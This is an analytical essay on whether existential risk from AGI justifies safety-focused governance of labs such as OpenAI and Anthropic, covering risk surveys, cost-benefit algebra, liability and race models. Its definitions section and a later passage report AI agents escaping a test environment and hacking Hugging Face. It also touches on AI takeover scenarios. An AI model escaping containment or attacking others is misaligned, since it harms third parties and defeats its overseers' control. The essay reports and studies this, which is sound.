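# Existential Risk from AGI as an Argument for Safety-Oriented Governance of Frontier Labs

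## The argument and the terms it uses

Supporters of the argument from existential risk to safety-oriented governance think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an artificial intelligence (AI) system as capable as a person at most mental work, could end human civilisation or cripple it for good. They conclude that the companies building AGI should answer to bodies with the power to put safety ahead of profit. Critics often accept part of the danger but doubt the remedy, because they think investors, customers, courts and regulators can make a company at least as careful. The dispute has affected how AI companies are governed. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees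 have no financial stake in the company.

### What the terms mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI somewhat differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that did most office work as well as a good professional, but only under supervision, would meet the first definition but not OpenAI's, which requires autonomy. Money has depended on the definition. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter about OpenAI's legal structure, that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a key investor, gave Microsoft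 no right to AGI technologies.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Permanence separates it from other disasters, however large. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could rebuild and prepare for the next one, which would be impossible after extinction. The AI scenario that worries people most is a system far more capable than humans that pursues a goal without weighing it against human values. A smaller incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attack was serious, but it left a victim,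 a culprit and a working legal system. Courts and regulators need all three to deter or correct a company, and an existential catastrophe might leave none of them.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who take no part in it. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) gives the standard example of a factory choosing between a cheap process that pollutes more and an expensive one that pollutes less. If it chooses the cheap one, its owners keep all the extra profit while the whole neighbourhood shares the pollution. Externalities can also be good. Other firms learn from an inventor's research without paying for it, so inventors tend to do less research than society would like. AI produces both sorts, so the concept alone does not show that labs go too fast. The California Attorney General's Office relied on the harmful sort in its lawsuit.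 Its *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) declared that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The court has yet to test that allegation.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the interest of another party or purpose rather than one's own. Its practical value depends on who can sue when a director breaches it, which differs among the three legal forms that matter for frontier labs.

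In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The plaintiff in *McRitchie*, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should consider the economy as a whole because most investors own shares in many companies. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case and held that directors owe their duties to investors in their own firm.

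A charity has no shareholders. US tax rules require it to operate exclusively for its charitable purposes and pass none of its earnings to private owners. Its directors owe their duty to those purposes. Typically only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce that duty, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from that benefit, and only shareholders who own a minimum stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

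### Five premises and the rival view

The argument has five premises.

1. Building AGI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe.
2. A company run for profit will accept more of that risk than humanity should.
3. A governing body with a public duty and override power can reduce the risk.
4. Markets, liability and law do not do enough without such a body.
5. The costs of such a body do not outweigh the gain.

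The argument concludes that frontier labs should be under safety-oriented governance, meaning rules and bodies placed over a company so that safety can prevail when it conflicts with profit. In premise 3, override power means the legal and practical ability to stop or change a profitable decision on safety grounds. A board that has the right to halt a product launch but learns of the launch from news reports has the legal ability without the practical one.

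A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance of existential catastrophe if labs run for profit under present markets and law, and *q* the chance if governing bodies with override power sit above them. Let *V* be the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and *C* the cost of the governance. The argument succeeds if

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

Premise 1 implies that *p* is large enough to matter, and premise 2 explains why *p* is higher than it should be. Premise 3 is that *q* is smaller than *p*. Premise 4 is that stronger markets, liability and law would not close the gap on their own, and premise 5 is the inequality itself.

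Suppose, to use invented figures, that *p* is 5 per cent. If the governing body would never in practice stop anything, *q* is also 5 per cent and the body achieves nothing, however much is at stake. If the body lowers the risk to 4.9 per cent, it removes one chance in a thousand of losing everything, which would justify spending a very large sum. But if the governed lab slows down and a careless rival overtakes it, *q* could be higher than *p*, and the same enormous *V* would count against the governance. A high estimate of the stakes is therefore not enough. Someone also has to show that the governance lowers the risk, and for this the argument relies mainly on premise 3.

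Defenders of commercial structures dispute premises 2 to 5. They argue that a lab that cannot raise the billions of dollars needed to train frontier models loses its influence over how the technology develops. In a 2025 court filing quoted by Hedley and colleagues, OpenAI complained that its structure made it harder to attract investors and skilled staff, since every significant competitor could offer conventional shares. Defenders also argue that commerce disciplines labs, because customers leave a supplier whose product fails them, investors can vote directors out or sue them, and large numbers of users find faults that a company's own testers miss. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, made the related case for "iterative deployment", releasing successively stronger models so that society can learn to cope with each before the next arrives. He also warned against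 a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. On this view, a small board that answers to no customer or investor is itself a risk, and there may be nobody to correct it when it is wrong.

### Three claims inside one conclusion

People who use the argument often fail to distinguish three conclusions. The existence claim is that frontier labs should have safety-oriented governance, whether or not they have it now. The retention claim is that a lab that already has it should keep it. The form claim is that the governance should take one particular legal form, such as control by a charity.

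The existence claim needs all five premises to hold for labs in general. It must apply even to Alphabet, Google's parent, which is an ordinary corporation and has never promised to be anything else. The claim does not specify what form the governing body should take.

The retention claim can rest on the same five premises, two of which become easier to defend. The body already exists, so nobody has to pay to set it up, and premise 3 requires only that it reduce risk more than whatever would replace it. The claim also has a separate legal basis that needs none of the five premises. Rose Chan Loui, writing in ProMarket in 2025, explained that a charity's purpose is a binding commitment to the public. A court will let a charity change its purpose only if that purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and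 in her view the difficulty of raising money to build AGI first did not make that purpose impracticable. A person who thinks the talk of extinction is nonsense could accept this legal argument, since it would also apply to a charity that ran a museum.

The letter by Hedley and colleagues is a retention argument, although readers can easily mistake it for a broader one. The signatories wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025 to oppose a plan that would have moved control of OpenAI from its charity to a public benefit corporation (PBC). They cited the danger of AGI at length, but conceded in a footnote that a commercial enterprise could in principle build AGI responsibly. Their complaint was that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard, had benefited from the promise, and now wanted to drop it under the pressure its structure was meant to resist. This is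 a strong argument about OpenAI, but it gives no reason to place a company like Meta under a charity's control.

Besides the five premises, the form claim requires that the favoured form give a governing body more effective override power than the alternatives do. An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose, while the public cannot enforce a PBC's, which is evidence for charity control. But legal enforceability is only part of override power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a reason for doubt, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders but then brought the pressure back by giving employees and big technology suppliers a stake in future profits. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their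 legal form. If she is right, the form claim is seriously weakened. The existence claim would survive, but its supporters would have to describe a stronger body than any of these companies has yet set up.

### How the argument entered corporate practice

OpenAI's founders acted on the argument in 2015, and their statements that year contain premises 2 and 3 in outline. In May, in an email that Hedley and colleagues reproduce, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". In its founding announcement that December, OpenAI (2015) called itself a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders wanted the world to have, by the time AI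 reached human level, a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter made the commitment more specific. "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," OpenAI wrote, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders while it gathered the large resources it expected to need. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

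This promise, known as the stop-and-assist clause, left much undefined. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious or how good its chances were, or what it would do if the leading rival were reckless, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also insisted that OpenAI had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Together, these passages gave OpenAI a reason to keep competing until a trustworthy rival was close to building AGI, and a duty to stop only then. Still, the promise was striking, because the directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly make it. Keeping it would mean handing their shareholders' assets to a competitor. Hedley and colleagues noted that Altman himself counted the freedom to stop and assist among the benefits of nonprofit control.

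OpenAI has since taken in outside investors and, in 2025, reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit. When Altman set out new principles in April 2026, he kept the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity but did not repeat the promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

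## How large the stakes are, and what they can justify

According to Premise 1, building AGI carries a real chance of existential catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to estimate that chance, so the evidence consists of arguments about how a catastrophe could happen and surveys in which researchers and forecasters give their own probability estimates.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

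AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers at intervals since 2016. For the 2023 wave, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about extinction in several wordings, including how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, figures that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more.

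AI Impacts ran the next wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the same general question had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. AI Impacts had written to 19,874 researchers, and about a tenth replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained in the analysis.

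A low response rate leaves room for bias, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues took steps to limit this and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they compared groups by traits like country and seniority and could not directly measure worry. The sample also probably contains too few people from frontier labs, who publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list, and this may bias the results in the other direction. The newest answers predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

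The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent numbers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity died within five years. The overall medians below come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, and those for slow and rapid progress come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

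| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of that size would kill more than 800 million people, but most of humanity could survive it. In a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022, experts gave a 12 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2100 and about a 3 per cent chance of extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also cites the extinction figure.

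Some of the highest estimates come from people inside the labs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50 per cent with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

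### Why the answers spread so widely

Part of the spread in risk estimates comes from people answering different questions. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity somehow spoils its future for good in that period at 46 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists only the 46 per cent figure for him, alongside estimates from under 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

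Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could easily make a virus capable of this, since every step of the manufacture has to go right. In the same article, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project found it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a human into making and releasing such a virus. But premise 1 also covers permanent loss of control, which does not require killing every survivor, so an argument against the plague scenario does not address it.

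Looser definitions of catastrophe produce higher risk estimates. In late 2025, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the panel judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM, "catastrophe" in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A large cyberattack might qualify on financial losses alone, so the results provide little evidence about premise 1.

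Risk estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public discussion at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the question asked them to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than those at frontier labs. Lab staff see systems before they are released, which is a reason to listen to them, but they may also have joined because they already believed AGI was close.

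Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 wave, researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked a similar question, about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking people to put a probability on extinction itself promotes the idea. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3 per cent of surveyed researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. That is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can worry most about misinformation and still think extinction has a 5 per cent chance.

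Even when people use the same definitions and dates, they disagree about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to resolve this disagreement among 22 people. The worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The groups looked for near-term events that would change each other's minds. Neither group moved much, and the institute expected one of the best such events to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

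So premise 1 holds only in a weak form. Many informed people think the chance is well above zero, but we cannot tell from the surveys whether it is nearer one in a thousand or one in five. That uncertainty may weaken the rest of the argument, depending on how burdensome the governance is.

### From a probability to a price

The inequality behind premise 5 is easier to use with Δ*p* for the reduction in risk, *p* − *q*, and *L* for the loss, *V*. It then reads

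Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

A conservative estimate counts only people now alive and values each life at $1 million. US agencies use roughly $10 million when they evaluate safety rules, though people in poorer countries can afford far less for safety. Eight billion lives then make *L* $8,000 trillion, about 70 times the world's yearly output. On this estimate, governance that costs $1 trillion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points.

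How demanding that is depends on the total risk. The next table gives the share of it that $1 trillion spent on governance would have to remove.

| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group, adversarial collaboration | 20% | 0.06% |
| AI Impacts median, December 2024 | 10% | 0.125% |
| LEAP experts, over 10% of people killed by 2100 | 5% | 2.5% |
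| Sceptical group, adversarial collaboration | 0.12% | about 10% |
| LeCun | under 0.01% | more than all of it |

The LEAP row uses a loss of 800 million lives, the minimum its definition allows. Someone who agrees with the sceptical forecasters can therefore support expensive governance if it removes about a tenth of the risk, but someone who agrees with LeCun cannot. The other estimates in the table are higher than both. At those estimates, governance needs to remove so little of the risk that the main question is whether it removes any.

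The argument so far doesn't rely on people who have yet to be born, but the best-known philosophical case for reducing existential risk does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 10,000 trillion lives are still to come if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. If each future life were worth $1 million, a reduction of one in ten billion would justify the $1 trillion.

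In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that if governments gave future lives such weight, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people now alive, which no democracy would accept. They instead used ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to decide how much to spend on road safety. A simple calculation for the United States alone values the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion in total, so an intervention that cut the risk of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth up to $3.4 trillion to them. Shulman and Thornley concluded that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do, and that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one based on the far future.

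Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reached a similar result with a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its yearly output to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. At the usual value of a life, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones then built a model in which a society gives up some consumption today to improve its chance of surviving to consume later. He found that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year (around $300 billion in the United States) to reduce AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no value. The result depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which Jones had to assume because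 nobody has measured it.

### Objections to the calculation

Critics object first to the probability estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to a class of similar past events or to a well-tested theory. Neither exists for AI extinction, which leaves personal judgement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and their forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that it must be possible to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Some of the people who give estimates concede much of this. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks,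 called 10 per cent within a decade not unreasonable but said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The objection rules out fine distinctions, such as setting a budget by whether the risk is 5 or 6 per cent, but it does not make inaction neutral. A government that does nothing because the probability is unknown acts the same way as one that has decided the probability is low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. One can also run the formula backwards, asking how high the probability would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost, and then whether anybody can rule out a probability that high. For a policy costing $1 trillion, LeCun thinks he can, but the sceptical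 superforecasters' median estimate is not low enough to rule it out.

Another objection is that the calculation makes people easy to exploit. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger with no weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. The man does not believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a minute chance of it outweighs the wallet. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by values without limit must hand over the wallet. By the same logic, the backers of any project could claim unlimited money by saying that it might slightly lower the risk of extinction.

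Supporters usually answer that the risk from AI is not minute, and the survey evidence supports them. But the mugging objection applies to Δ*p*, the reduction in risk, which can be minute even when *p* is 10 per cent. Changing one company's board might alter the world's risk by one part in a million, or not at all. With Bostrom's count of future lives, a reduction of one in ten billion would justify spending a trillion dollars, and no conceivable evidence could distinguish such an effect from zero. If only living people count, the reduction needed to justify that spending rises to one in 8,000. That is still too small to measure directly, but large enough that a supporter should be able to describe how the reduction comes about, for example by naming a dangerous release that the governing body would have stopped.

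In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and institutions took that long to adapt. They argue that a more capable model does not gain power over the world by itself, since people control its access and can withhold it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and warn that measures designed to stop a superintelligence, such as keeping advanced models in a few hands, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. If they are right, *p* is small, *C* is larger than supporters admit, and some kinds of governance do harm.

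Much of this disagreement is about speed. The LEAP experts' median for 2100 is 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid, and forecasters on both sides agreed that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against part of the normal-technology view. OpenAI's agents broke out during one of the company's own tests, which did not depend on customers adopting anything, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can fairly reply that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, with ordinary remedies. A system that could also defeat those remedies would be much harder to reconcile with their view.

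Delaying advanced AI would lose lives as well as money. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevents one death in ten, for instance by finding new drugs, a one-year delay leads to six million more deaths, a loss of $6 trillion at $1 million per life. Governance that causes this delay has to lower existential risk by about 0.075 percentage points to make up for it. That is less than a hundredth of the risk at the AI Impacts median of 10 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of it at the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. Jones similarly found in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that people should accept a much larger existential risk from AI if it would also lengthen lives.

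Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) answers this objection by estimating that, for someone who values all future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Supporters who count only the living cannot use that answer, and for them the lives lost to delay are the most serious harm. They can reply that over half of those 60 million deaths are of old people, so the loss is smaller when counted in years of life, and that a halt of a few weeks would lose far fewer lives than a halt of a year. They can also say that the public loses few of the benefits if one lab waits while rivals release similar systems, but then waiting also removes little of the risk.

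### What large stakes cannot show

These objections all concern the size of *p*, *L* or *C*. The greatest difficulty for the argument is that Δ*p* could be negative, because governance could allow a reckless rival to take the lead. *L* multiplies Δ*p* whether it is positive or negative, so larger stakes also make a harmful policy worse.

Suppose a reform has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 percentage points, worth $1.6 trillion at the conservative value of *L*. If the two chances are swapped, the reform does $1.6 trillion of expected harm. Counting Bostrom's future lives would make both figures more than a million times larger without helping to decide which is correct. Someone who cares a great deal about extinction therefore has more reason to find out whether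 the reform lowers the risk on balance, but no more reason to assume that it does.

The size of the stakes does not show which remedy is best either. The same $8,000 trillion could justify a charity in control of a lab, a government licensing agency, a large programme of safety research or a ban on the most dangerous training runs. A governing body therefore has to lower the risk by more than the same money and delay would if spent another way. Jones modelled spending that reduces risk, and Shulman and Thornley considered what governments should pay. Neither work estimated how much a trust or a board committee reduces the risk a company poses, so a supporter who cites them still has to establish premise 3 separately.

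## Why a company run for profit may accept too much risk

Premise 2 is that a company run for profit will accept more existential risk than humanity should. This could happen even if its executives are careful and serve the shareholders faithfully, because shareholders would receive only part of the benefits AGI might bring and bear only a small fraction of the harm it might cause. The premise is hardest to defend when the danger would kill the shareholders too.

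### Two break-even points

Take a company worth $1 trillion that could build AGI. Success would add $2 trillion to its value, and a catastrophe would wipe it out. These numbers are illustrative, like the others in this example. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the owners gain on average as long as

(1 − *p*) × 2 > *p* × 1,

which holds for any *p* below two-thirds, or about 67 per cent.

Suppose safe AGI would be worth $100 trillion to the world and a catastrophe would cost $8,000 trillion. The second figure is the previous section's conservative estimate of the value of all living people's lives. By the same calculation as for the owners, society gains on average only if *p* is below 100 ÷ 8,100, or about 1.2 per cent. Between 1.2 and 67 per cent, the owners profit on average from a gamble that society should refuse. At 10 per cent, the owners gain $1.7 trillion on average, while society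 loses $710 trillion.

The gap comes from the ratio of loss to gain. The owners could lose half as much as they could gain, while society could lose 80 times as much as it could gain. The company also collects only $2 trillion of the $100 trillion benefit and ignores the rest, which pushes companies toward too much caution, as happens with ordinary research. If a catastrophe cost the world only $50 trillion, the two break-even points would be the same, and at any lower cost the company would be more cautious than society. So the example supports premise 2 only for very large losses.

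A second gap appears after the company has decided to go ahead. Suppose a $100 billion safety programme would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent. The difference between success and ruin is worth $3 trillion to the owners, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth only $30 billion to them, and they would reject the programme. The same cut is worth $81 trillion to society. Even if the loss from a catastrophe were only $50 trillion, the programme would be worth $1.5 trillion to society, and the owners would still reject it. A company can therefore be right to build AGI and still spend far too little on safety.

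### Harm beyond what a company owns

The law normally makes a company take account of harm to others by making it pay damages, but a company cannot pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 in liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it could never pay more than that.

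In Shavell's model, someone who might cause an accident chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause a loss *L*, the best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

Consider someone who is liable for any accident he causes but whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*. If he is indifferent to risk, he minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y* instead. He takes less care than he should, and takes none if his assets are small enough. He may also engage in a dangerous activity that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm. The trillion-dollar company in the example could pay for 1/8,000 of the harm from the catastrophe.

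A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless, does better in the model. Proper care removes all liability, so even a company that could not cover the full loss may find care worthwhile. But a court has to know what proper care is, which is hard for a kind of system nobody has built. A careful company also pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, so the rule does not discourage it from taking up the activity.

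Neither rule works after extinction, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. In smaller disasters, the cap on what a company can be made to pay still matters. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, victims of a frontier lab would bear any damages it could not pay, and the rewards for reaching the market first make the problem worse. Insurance and liability reform might raise the cap, but neither can make a company pay for a loss thousands of times its value.

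Companies have failed to take care even when the victims were their own customers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, describes how the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections in 1937. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether the liquid was poisonous, because the law did not require that test. The liquid contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, although Massengill had nothing to gain from poisoning its customers. One old case cannot show how often this happens. Doctors traced those deaths to the product within about a month, but harm from an AI system to people who never bought it could be much harder to trace.

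### What rivals add

A lab with competitors has another reason to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

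A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while one with *e* = 1 finds it as bad as a disaster.

The model has an equilibrium when no team can gain by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs. Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*. In return it accepts an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. Gain and cost balance when

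*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and if the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. Extra teams raise the danger because each one is less likely to win without cutting corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information raises the danger too. The table applies their formulas to a race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

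| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak knows that it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. Additional teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

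Armstrong and colleagues' model describes one race in which each team chooses its level of safety once, the winner takes everything, and safety always reduces speed. Real labs release several AI models a year, watch each other's releases and can change their plans, and customers may prefer the safer product. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that one could add uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams and a race that unfolds over time.

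Such changes can reverse the result about information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe, and the danger begins when the leading firm passes that level. In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness helps if rivals have time to respond to each other and hurts if they do not. Labs seem to have had that time so far, but they might not in the last months before AGI.

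The result about the number of firms is more robust, since economists have reached it with quite different models. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found that each additional firm leads all firms to shift resources from safety to speed, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

### The owners would die too

A factory owner can live upwind of his own smoke, but human extinction would kill a lab's founders, staff and shareholders, and their children, along with everyone else. If they take this into account, they have a strong private reason to be careful, and the comparison between 67 and 1.2 per cent is misleading.

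The example can include the owners' lives, valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure US agencies use, while the value for society stays at the world average of $1 million per life.

| Whose gamble | Gain from success | Loss in a catastrophe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, counting money only | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 67% |
| 1,000 large owners, counting their lives | $2 trillion | $1.01 trillion | 66% |
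| 10 million small owners, counting their lives | $2 trillion | $101 trillion | 1.9% |
| Society | $100 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 1.2% |

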